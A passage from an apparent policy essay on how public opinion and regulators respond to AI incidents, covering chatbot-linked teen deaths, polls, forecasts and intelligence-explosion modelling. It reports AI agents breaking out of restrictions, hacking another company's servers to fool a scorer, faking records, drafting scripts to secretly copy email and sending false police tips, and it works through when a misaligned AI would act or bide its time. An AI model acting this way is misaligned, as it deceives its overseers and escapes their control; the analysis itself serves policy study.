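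That is an unusually strong response for this subject. Five states acted, at least two of them twice, and the companies changed their products. Legislators had a ready solution, since New York's law borrows its age checks from an earlier law on social media feeds. The industry could also accept the remedy. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in negotiating the California law.

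It was slow, however. Adam's Law came about 17 months after Adam Raine's death. A Pew survey cited in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) found that by 2025 64% of American teenagers were already using chatbots, 19% of them for mental health advice.

### One victim and many

Psychologists call the tendency to care more about one known person than about many unknown ones the *identifiable victim effect*. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but will hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause slightly more deaths.

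In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the girl's story.

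The chatbot cases fit this pattern well. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. California named its law after one boy, although this figure describes the scale of the problem far better than any single case. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these people.

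The laboratory evidence that people respond more to a named victim than to a statistic is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 2016 review that combined 41 results found only a very small average effect, and a 2023 repeat of the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people found none. Donations of a few dollars may also be a poor guide to how legislators behave. Besides making the victims known, the families in these cases hired lawyers, released transcripts and testified to Congress. Victims who have laws named after them are also easier to remember than the many who don't. A named victim probably helps, but mainly when someone keeps telling the story and there is a company to hold responsible.

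The newest laws protect minors, although several of the lawsuits concern adults. They treat the harm as the result of a product that is unsafe for children, not as a sign that companies cannot fully control what their systems learn to do. New York's ban on flattery comes closest to this wider problem, because chatbots tend to flatter when their training rewards answers that people like. But the ban covers only minors and doesn't address the cause of the flattery.

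### Would job loss move more voters than a disaster?

There is a good case that gradual job losses would be noticed strongly. People who lose a career remember it when they vote, whereas fear after a disaster tends to fade within weeks. Job losses also affect families, landlords and local shops, and people can notice them without believing any forecast about superintelligence. Trade with China is a precedent. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, with no single day marking the loss. Areas hit harder by this competition shifted towards the Republicans in presidential elections, and by 2016 trade was a central issue.

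The same precedent supports the sceptics. Voters got some help with retraining, and later tariffs. People who lose work to AI would ask for income, retraining, taxes on AI companies or limits on layoffs. These might be good policies, but none of them makes an AI system easier to control. The number of jobs a system takes doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Compensation could even strengthen the case for building faster, since a government that pays displaced workers from taxes on AI companies needs those companies to keep growing.

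That reply is strong but incomplete, because some economic grievances lead to measures that slow AI, whatever their motive. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres, driven largely by pressure on local electricity and water supplies, as one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterms. New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction. Such halts limit the computing power available for training both dangerous and useful systems, although companies can build elsewhere.

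Job loss may matter most in combination with a separate event. Kingdon thought an event needs an existing worry behind it, and years of weak hiring could create that worry. If a cyberattack or a rogue agent incident followed, the public would already want restrictions on AI companies, and legislators would have to decide whether the restrictions should cover jobs, safety or both.

A plausible first case is a continuation of the present trend, in which entry-level jobs in exposed occupations keep declining for several more years:

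- Visibility: low. Many people would know about it, but there would be no particular day to report. A large employer that cut thousands of jobs and named AI would raise this to medium, and a rapid rise in unemployment to high.
- Attribution: medium. Most people would give AI some of the blame, but economists would keep disagreeing, and interest rates, remote work and employers would share it.
- Emotional resonance: medium. Those who couldn't start a career would feel it strongly, while people in secure jobs would find it worrying but remote.

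A death like Adam Raine's would rate high for emotional resonance but medium for visibility and attribution, because the news reaches the public late and the company disputes the cause.

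## How opinion and policy moved after past AI incidents

The ratings for the seven types of event are forecasts of how people would react, and people have now reacted to several real incidents. To check a forecast properly, a pollster must ask the same question shortly before and shortly after an event. Few pollsters have done so, because nobody knows in advance when an event will happen.

### Polls taken before and after

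The largest rise in American concern about AI came without a disaster. In December 2022, 38% of about 11,000 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the share was 52%. Those eight months included Sydney's threats, but also the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, and public warnings from leading researchers that AI could cause human extinction, so nobody can tell how much Sydney contributed. The share then barely moved, and was 50% in June 2025.

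The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 should be easier to study, because Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March. In its poll ending on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults called the effect negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But OpenAI had admitted its part on 21 July, so the August poll doesn't show what people thought before the news. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for slower development came in the same weeks as the rise and may have contributed to it. The rise may also be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points for the September poll, and if the August sample was about as large, the two polls could differ by almost 4 points without any real change in opinion.

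Gallup and Bentley University found a larger rise. Nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The share had been 40% in 2023, so most of this rise reversed an earlier fall. If Gallup ran the survey in the spring, as in previous rounds, the rise came before the break-in.

Comparing different polls can make opinion seem to have changed when it has not. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 57% called AI bad for society, compared with 39% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. But nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or did not answer.

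Single polls can still show what people feared after a summer of hacking incidents. In the ABC poll, the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many lost jobs and 33% for human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, largely because most thought the country had to stay ahead of China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, which fits the idea that job losses could make people react more strongly to a later shock.

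In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults, 48% said that AI should never pick military targets and 24% were open to it, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. Pollsters could use this as a baseline and ask the question again to see whether the strike on the school in Minab changed many minds.

A King's College London survey in May 2026 found that 41% of the British public were afraid of AI and that two-thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development (ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*). No comparable poll seems to have appeared in the first week after the attack on the benefits system, so Andy Burnham was not responding to any measured change in opinion.

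These polls measure attitudes better than they measure attention. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, but people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Counting news stories and web searches before and after each incident, much as Birkland suggests, would test the visibility ratings better.

### What experiments add

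An experiment avoids the problem of timing because researchers decide who learns about an event and compare them with people who don't. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports the most relevant one, which divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of about 500 in June 2024. Three groups each learned about a different campaign use of AI (deceiving voters, reaching them, or running the campaign), and the fourth learned nothing.

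People who learned about deception became more supportive of strict AI regulation, including a ban on AI development. In a second experiment with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues named the party responsible for the deception. Neither supporters nor opponents thought significantly less of the party.

This is some evidence that people don't simply blame the campaign behind a deepfake. They seem to have directed their anger at the technology instead, which is what MIRI means by backlash. But the researchers measured opinions straight after people had read about the deception, when the effect was probably strongest. Concern about deepfakes was also widespread after the midterm elections, yet no broad demand for a ban followed.

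The experiment used real or alleged campaign practices, so it doesn't show how people would react to a disaster. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested something a little closer to that in three experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. A headline would still affect people much less than a blackout or a hospital full of victims.

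### What would change a sceptic's mind

Charbel-Raphaël's doubts about warning shots drew on a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, but the figures cited make disasters look less persuasive than the study found.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Over that time, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%.

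Participants also considered events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if each one did. They spent about ten minutes on most events and about an hour on a few. The table gives the median estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Sceptics' chance of catastrophe if it does | Worried group's chance of catastrophe if it does |
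|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 1% | 0.25% | 20% |
| The same finding | 1 hour | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
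| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |

Charbel-Raphaël was right that the evaluators' finding would move sceptics to 1%. But the sceptics gave 0.25% as their answer for the single, smaller disaster, not for one with 100,000 deaths. By coincidence, they also gave the pair of disasters a 0.25% chance of happening. After the pair, they would move to 0.32% with ten minutes' thought and to 1.3% with an hour's. When both events get the same amount of thought, the disasters move sceptics slightly more than the evaluators' finding does.

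The sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise to only 1.3% if the two disasters happened, mostly because they think that killing everyone is hard and that society would respond. A person who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried very often. But the sceptics thought the two disasters so unlikely that they could have gone up to 40% without being inconsistent (0.1% ÷ 0.25%).

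Oddly, the worried group's last answer implies that two disasters would leave them less worried than they were. They may have expected the disasters to force governments to act in time. During the study, six of them lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after GPT-4's release. With so few people, though, the median could also have shifted by chance.

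Several other questions resemble the events of 2026. Participants considered a world in which AI was behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a breach had killed or injured a hundred people. The sceptics' estimate rose only to 0.12%, and the worried group's stayed at 21%. The definition of a disaster excluded falls in companies' market value, so November's slump would not have counted. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that a developer would try to disable an expensive model after the model had sought power, for instance by hacking on its own, and said this would raise their estimate to 0.2%. The Hugging Face break-in comes close to that scenario.

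For both groups, the most informative event by 2030 would be people they already trusted changing their minds. The sceptics would raise their own estimate to 1% if other superforecasters' median estimate reached 5%. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people check how others are reacting before they respond to a sign of danger. It also suggests that a shock persuades sceptics partly by first persuading another sceptic they respect.

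These are 22 people's guesses about their own future beliefs, made before any of the large incidents. They also concern the chance of catastrophe, not support for regulation. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so someone who moved from 0.1% to 1% might well want strict rules.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

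California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, and officials learned of it from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

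The crash caused the suspension, since the DMV had announced no plan to withdraw the permits. But the department already had the power to withdraw them, and it had been losing patience with Cruise. In August it had asked the company to halve its fleet after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. The dispute about the video probably contributed as much to the suspension as the injury did.

The response was quick and severe but narrow. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded its service in California the following year. Regulators treated the crash as evidence about one company's cars and honesty, and hardly anyone took it as a warning about more capable AI.

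### After the Hugging Face break-in

The AI companies acted before any legislature did. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. When another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

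The incidents very likely caused the September pause, which followed within days and covered the activity that had gone wrong. It is less clear whether they caused the August pause. On 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, which would have required tighter controls anyway. The August pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

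Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September. The incident caused both that inquiry and California's lawsuit of 16 November, since both concern it directly. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies may not have been a response to it. Officials confirmed that investigation on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role.

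On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", said the signatories had agreed to police themselves, The Pulse of NH reported. Amodei and other executives had been publicly calling for restraint for more than two weeks, and their warnings explain the accord more directly than a break-in ten weeks earlier, though the break-in made those warnings easier to believe. Congress had done little by late September, and the House was in recess until November, The Straits Times reported.

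New state laws are weak evidence that the break-in influenced legislators. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, seven months before the break-in. California's and New York's new chatbot rules followed teenagers' deaths, and none of them deals with agents that escape a test.

### After the attack on the UK's benefits system

Burnham announced his response four days after the attack. He told the Department for Work and Pensions to commission an expert-led review and asked the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, for a rapid assessment of cyber defences in every department. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, he said, according to IBTimes UK.

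The attack clearly caused the two reviews, but not the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers also promised to pass. The government had introduced the bill in November 2025, and it already covered data centres and IT contractors and required companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The new part is a planned amendment requiring a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The attack on a government department made this modest step hard to avoid.

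It is harder to tell whether the attack prompted the committee. Burnham announced it while answering questions about the attack, but he had also just received the AI Security Institute's letter. According to LBC, he told MPs that nations must "urgently come together to draw a line in the sand", a much larger aim than protecting benefit payments. He may have already wanted the committee and used the attack as an opportunity to announce it.

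Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said the cyberattack on Britain's welfare system seemed to confirm how vulnerable the state's IT was. She proposed making one minister responsible for protecting it, according to HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report.

### What went with a response

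| Step | Time after the incident | Already under way? | Did the incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends Cruise's permits | 22 days | No, though the DMV had asked for a smaller fleet | Yes |
| OpenAI's August pause | About a month | Partly, because of Astra's hacking ability | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | Days | No | Very likely |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Began before OpenAI's disclosure | Yes | No |
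| California sues OpenAI | Four months | No | Yes |
| White House accord | Ten weeks | Executives were already calling for restraint | Unclear, perhaps hastened |
| UK reviews of cyber defences | Four days | No | Yes |
| UK resilience bill | Not yet passed | Yes, for a year | At most hastened |
| UK AI Cabinet Committee | Four days | Unknown | Unclear |

Every fast step used a power that someone already held. The DMV could withdraw a permit, OpenAI could stop its own training, a prime minister could order his departments to review their defences, and the FCC could rule quickly on the fake Biden calls by interpreting an existing law. Steps that need a vote have taken much longer or have not happened.

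Responses also tended to follow incidents where a single organisation could be held responsible. Investigators could name Cruise and OpenAI, and both were accused of being slow or less than open with the authorities. In Britain the attackers were unknown, so the prime minister gave orders to the victim, the one organisation that had to follow them.

The amount of harm explains much less of the response. Nobody died in the three incidents, and the only person badly hurt was a woman whom a human driver had hit first. Public opinion doesn't explain much either, since no poll shows a clear shift between any of these incidents and the response to it. Officials and companies seem to have acted on their own judgement, or on what they expected the public to think.

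Three incidents can't establish a rule, especially as they were chosen because a response followed. The Swiss attacks, the agents that read Indian business records and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship all drew weaker responses, although two of those three also had an identifiable organisation at fault. Timing, or one determined official, may explain the differences. The most reliable pattern is that quick responses rely on existing powers, because it also fits the trading pauses that regulators introduced within weeks of the 2010 flash crash. It implies that the quick response to a first shock will depend largely on what regulators are already allowed to do.

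## Which shocks are likely to come before more dangerous AI

An event comes "before" more dangerous AI, in the sense used here, only if it leaves enough time for a response to take effect before AI can cause the larger harm. Suppose an incident happens in January, and AI becomes able to cause the larger harm two years later. A law that takes effect 17 months after the incident would come in time, but one that takes effect after 30 months would not.

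Nobody knows when the larger harm would begin, and the timing differs from one danger to another. For AI that escapes human control, a usable marker is a UN scientific panel's September 2026 definition of loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening. The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case, because OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down but didn't notice for days that it needed to, and the larger harm would begin when shutting them down no longer worked.

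A response can also move the date. If companies pause their riskiest work for a few months, legislators gain those months.

### The argument that misaligned AI would give no warning

When Daniel Kokotajlo asked for plausible warning shots in 2020, he explained why he doubted that misaligned AI would provide one. His argument has four premises:

- A system that is too weak to take over does too little damage to scare people.
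- A system strong enough to take over would succeed if it tried.
- The range of ability between those two is very narrow.
- A system inside that range would probably recognise its position and wait, instead of trying something risky.

So people would see either nothing alarming or a successful takeover. Kokotajlo allowed for one exception, in which a system with little to gain from waiting attempts a takeover with a 1% chance of success and gets part of the way. He thought something like that was about 5% likely. The argument covers only AI that pursues its own aims, so it gives no reason to doubt that deepfakes, hackers or a pandemic could provide a warning. Kokotajlo was also looking for an event that would change the minds of half the sceptics.

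Events in 2026 go against the premise about weak systems, at least for specialists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to take over anything, yet Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, described a told-you-so moment for researchers who had called for a slowdown. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the reporters that the attack should be taken as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Small and uncertain movement in the polls suggests that the wider public was less impressed. Other incidents drew little notice. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a Gemini model that in May got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords, and an Anthropic model that in July sent Philadelphia's police a false anonymous tip about a murder.

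Nobody can yet test whether a system strong enough to take over would succeed, because no such system exists. July's agents show how a very capable system can fail. They were skilled enough to hack into another company's servers, but they did it to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. AI abilities develop unevenly, and a long plan can fail at its weakest step. If a takeover needed five abilities, and a system had a 95% chance of success on four but only 10% on the fifth, it would succeed about 8% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.1). Its failed attempts could still do frightening damage. Uneven abilities therefore make the middle range much wider than Kokotajlo assumed.

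A reader of his 2020 post suggested that an AI might also fail by wrecking the data centre it depends on, because it doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine. OpenAI's agents did something slightly similar in early July when they knocked out one of the company's own services.

July's agents did not wait, which makes sense if they had little to gain by waiting. A system does better to act now if its present chance of success is higher than its later chance multiplied by the probability that it will still be running with the same goals. Suppose its chance is 1% today and would be 40% in two years, but companies retrain or replace their models so often that it has only a 2% probability of lasting that long unchanged. Waiting then gives it a 0.8% chance of success, so it does better to act now. These figures are invented, but companies do replace their models every few months.

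There are some signs of the abilities an AI would need to bide its time. July's agents faked some of their records, though to deceive a scorer and not their overseers. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the scripts were a side effect of training its models to resist *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI reads. The unused scripts would look the same whether the agent was biding its time or had simply moved on to something else, though someone who already expects AI to bide its time could see them as an example.

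The events of 2026 show that not every misaligned system will wait, but incidents can't rule out that some are waiting, because a system that waits successfully doesn't cause any.

A 2020 reply to Kokotajlo came closer to predicting what has happened. It expected plenty of AI systems to fail in ways that looked like malice and then cover up the failure, with occasional high-profile blow-ups. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, and agreed that a series of smaller events was much more likely than a single large one and could be as persuasive. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). News of the Hugging Face break-in probably encouraged people to report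 more, so the true rise may be smaller.

According to the same reply, developers would eliminate the crude failures one by one until only those of patient, treacherous systems remained. If so, the visible warnings would come early, and a fall in the Observatory's count after 2026 could mean either that AI had become safer or that the remaining failures had become harder to see. Kokotajlo's argument is a weak reason to expect no warning at all, but a good reason not to expect one from the most dangerous systems.

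### What has already happened

By early December 2026, there had been at least a small, alleged or disputed case of each of the seven types. The table starts with the types that have clearly occurred.

| Type of event | Stage | Main cases so far | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and election crises | Already seen | Slovakia, 2023; New Hampshire, 2024 | A fake that changed a national result |
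| Agents acting without permission | Already seen | Hugging Face, July 2026 | An escaped agent that caused deaths or a long disruption |
| Cyberattacks carried out with AI | Already seen | Swiss infrastructure operators, November 2026 | An AI attack that cut off power or water |
| Job losses and other diffuse harms | Already seen, cause disputed | Weak hiring of young workers; lawsuits over teenagers' deaths | Mass unemployment caused by AI |
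| Military incidents | Small or disputed | The near-boarding of a Chinese ship, 2026 | Many deaths that all sides blame on an AI error |
| Market crashes | Small | Automated selling in the slump of November 2026 | A crash that AI traders started |
| Biological near-misses | Small or alleged | The alleged Indian plot, 2025 | An outbreak that AI helped to cause |

The four types of event that have clearly occurred need little more than software and an internet connection. A biological attack also needs a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and companies still disagree about how much their models help.

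Among the larger events in the last column, a cyberattack that stops an essential service looks likely to come first, because the necessary abilities already exist and many people want to use them. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion newsletter that cites USA Today, mentions an FBI alert of 13 November about hackers using ARTEX, a free AI-driven tool, to automate break-ins from finding targets to stealing data. Russell said that loss-of-control events "could easily occur in financial markets". That is plausible, but few firms yet let agents trade freely, so a crash started by AI traders will probably take longer. The timing of an outbreak is the hardest to predict, because it could come last or come suddenly from an unmonitored state laboratory.

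### Forecasts with dates

The most specific official forecast comes from Britain's NCSC. On 3 November 2026 it judged that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) On British intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means roughly an 80 to 90% chance. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reported the forecast as only "likely", which means 55 to 75% on the same scale.

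The terms leave room for argument:

- "By 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* paraphrased it as between now and 2028.
- "AI-powered malware" might mean software that a model wrote, or software that consults a model while it runs.
- An attack could satisfy the forecast without succeeding or disrupting anything.

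The NCSC would also have to find the AI in the malware and tell the public. In October hackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets. Some units rose above 50°C, and shops threw away food. Nobody has publicly tied AI to that attack, so a similar one in Britain would not settle the forecast, but shoppers would notice it much more than many attacks that would settle it.

For a base rate, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 337 cases in which the agency gave support, and 80 classed as nationally significant. These figures include attacks with and without AI. As an invented example, if one in twenty of the nationally significant attacks were ransomware against critical infrastructure, there would be about nine of these ransomware attacks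 between November 2026 and the end of 2028. If AI-powered malware featured in one in five of them, the chance that it featured in at least one would be about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). By the start of 2028, there would be about five attacks and the chance would be 67%. On these assumptions, the NCSC could be right even if AI-powered malware remained fairly rare.

The assessment behind the forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check its reasoning, though they can check the agency's earlier forecasts. The NCSC had previously judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of states and criminals the means to break into computer systems by 2027, and the events of 2026 support that. In June it thought attackers would likely be using AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale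 across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. By November it was reporting automated attacks on known weaknesses in several sectors, though not yet at that scale. The tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked, IBTimes UK reported. The agency has a decent record, but its forecasts so far have concerned wider use of existing kinds of attack.

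Incident databases give a vaguer picture. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards, which averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They projected three paths to 2030: more than 2,500 a month if adoption goes unchecked, around 1,000 with moderate growth, and fewer than today under strong regulation. This range is too wide to rule out much. Even the highest path assumes a sharp slowdown, since the count had doubled about every 15 months until late 2023, and at that rate it would reach roughly 14,000 a month by 2030. The OECD finds incidents through news reports, so the count also rises when journalists take more interest in AI. A blackout would add little more to it than another misleading video would.

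The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems of that time lacked the abilities to cause a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control was. Because the report's conclusion is about systems of that time, a later event could not prove it wrong, as one could the NCSC's judgement.

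The Forecasting Research Institute's question about 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days had clearer terms, and nothing so far appears to meet them. The median sceptic gave a 3% chance by 2030, or about 0.4% a year. But even if the true chance were 20% a year, there would be a 41% chance of four years without such a disaster (0.8⁴), so the absence of one since ChatGPT's release is weak support for the sceptics. Some AI company insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, but nobody has said what would count as major.

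### When AI speeds up AI research

All these forecasts assume that a year will bring roughly as much AI progress as it does now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why that might not hold. Its 22 contributors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. An *intelligence explosion* would compress years of progress into months or less.

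Whether the loop accelerates depends on two opposing forces. More capable AI supplies more research labour, but ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues combine the two in a number called *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

They then work out how fast the acceleration would be if AI did all of the research:

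1. The software behind AI now doubles in efficiency about every 4.5 months.
2. On the average of the central estimates, each doubling raises the pace of progress by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6.
3. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total.
4. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

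This model is simplified. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1. The calculation leaves out limits on computing power, which might stop the acceleration, though the evidence on that is mixed. AI does not yet do all of the research, and Chan and colleagues think the gains so far are smaller than an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting close. AI might also become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give people more time.

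Acceleration would affect some responses more than others. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Companies also use their best systems internally first, so much of the acceleration could happen before outsiders knew they had less time.

### A law against a doubling time

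Even without an intelligence explosion, the time it takes to make a law can be compared with the speed of AI progress. California's governor signed Adam's Law about 17 months after Adam Raine died. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it. A law that took that long at both stages would take effect about 29 months after the shock.

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Chan and colleagues note that this length doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. The table shows how much task length would grow during each response.

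| Response | Time after the shock | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator uses a power it already has | 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| A law is signed | 17 months | 5 times | 51 times |
| The law takes effect | 29 months | 18 times | About 800 times |

If the shock involved a system that could do an eight-hour day's work, then by the time the governor signed the law, the best systems would be able to do a little over a week's work at the slower rate and about ten weeks' work at the faster one. The law would have been written in response to an obsolete system. The 800-fold figure is much less reliable, because few trends hold for that many doublings, and task length doesn't measure danger directly.

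An explosion in AI progress would make the comparison worse. In the model above, progress becomes ten times as fast over 17 months, which is how long Adam's Law took. If progress then stayed at that pace, the further year before the law took effect would contain ten years of progress at today's speed.

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that AI could be doing AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. If the more dangerous period started then, a shock would have to happen by about January 2027 for a law as slow as Adam's to be signed in time. A shock in mid-2027, well within the insiders' window, would be too late. But the mid-2028 date is uncertain, and AI that can do long research projects can't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

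Legislators can also move much faster when the measures are ready, as Congress did when it passed the USA Patriot Act within about six weeks of the September 2001 attacks. At the faster doubling time, six weeks after a shock AI systems would be able to do tasks about 1.4 times as long as the systems behind it could, compared with 51 times as long after 17 months. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, since legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. They suggest emergency plans for a loss of control and ways to pause particular research inside data centres. Some preparation has begun. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the British government has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond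 to uncontrolled AI agents.

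## When the first shock points to the wrong risk

A shock can bring a quick response and still leave people exposed to a worse danger. Suppose criminals used AI to black out a city. Voters would fear hackers, and the government would pay for better defences at power stations, while AI companies kept building systems that nobody knows how to control. The AI companies might even build them faster, because power companies would now be buying AI to defend themselves.

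Written out as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. The first event that most people notice shows one of AI's dangers.
2. People become more worried about that danger than about the others.
3. Politicians choose measures that fit it.
4. The largest danger stays as it was or grows.

### One break-in, several lessons

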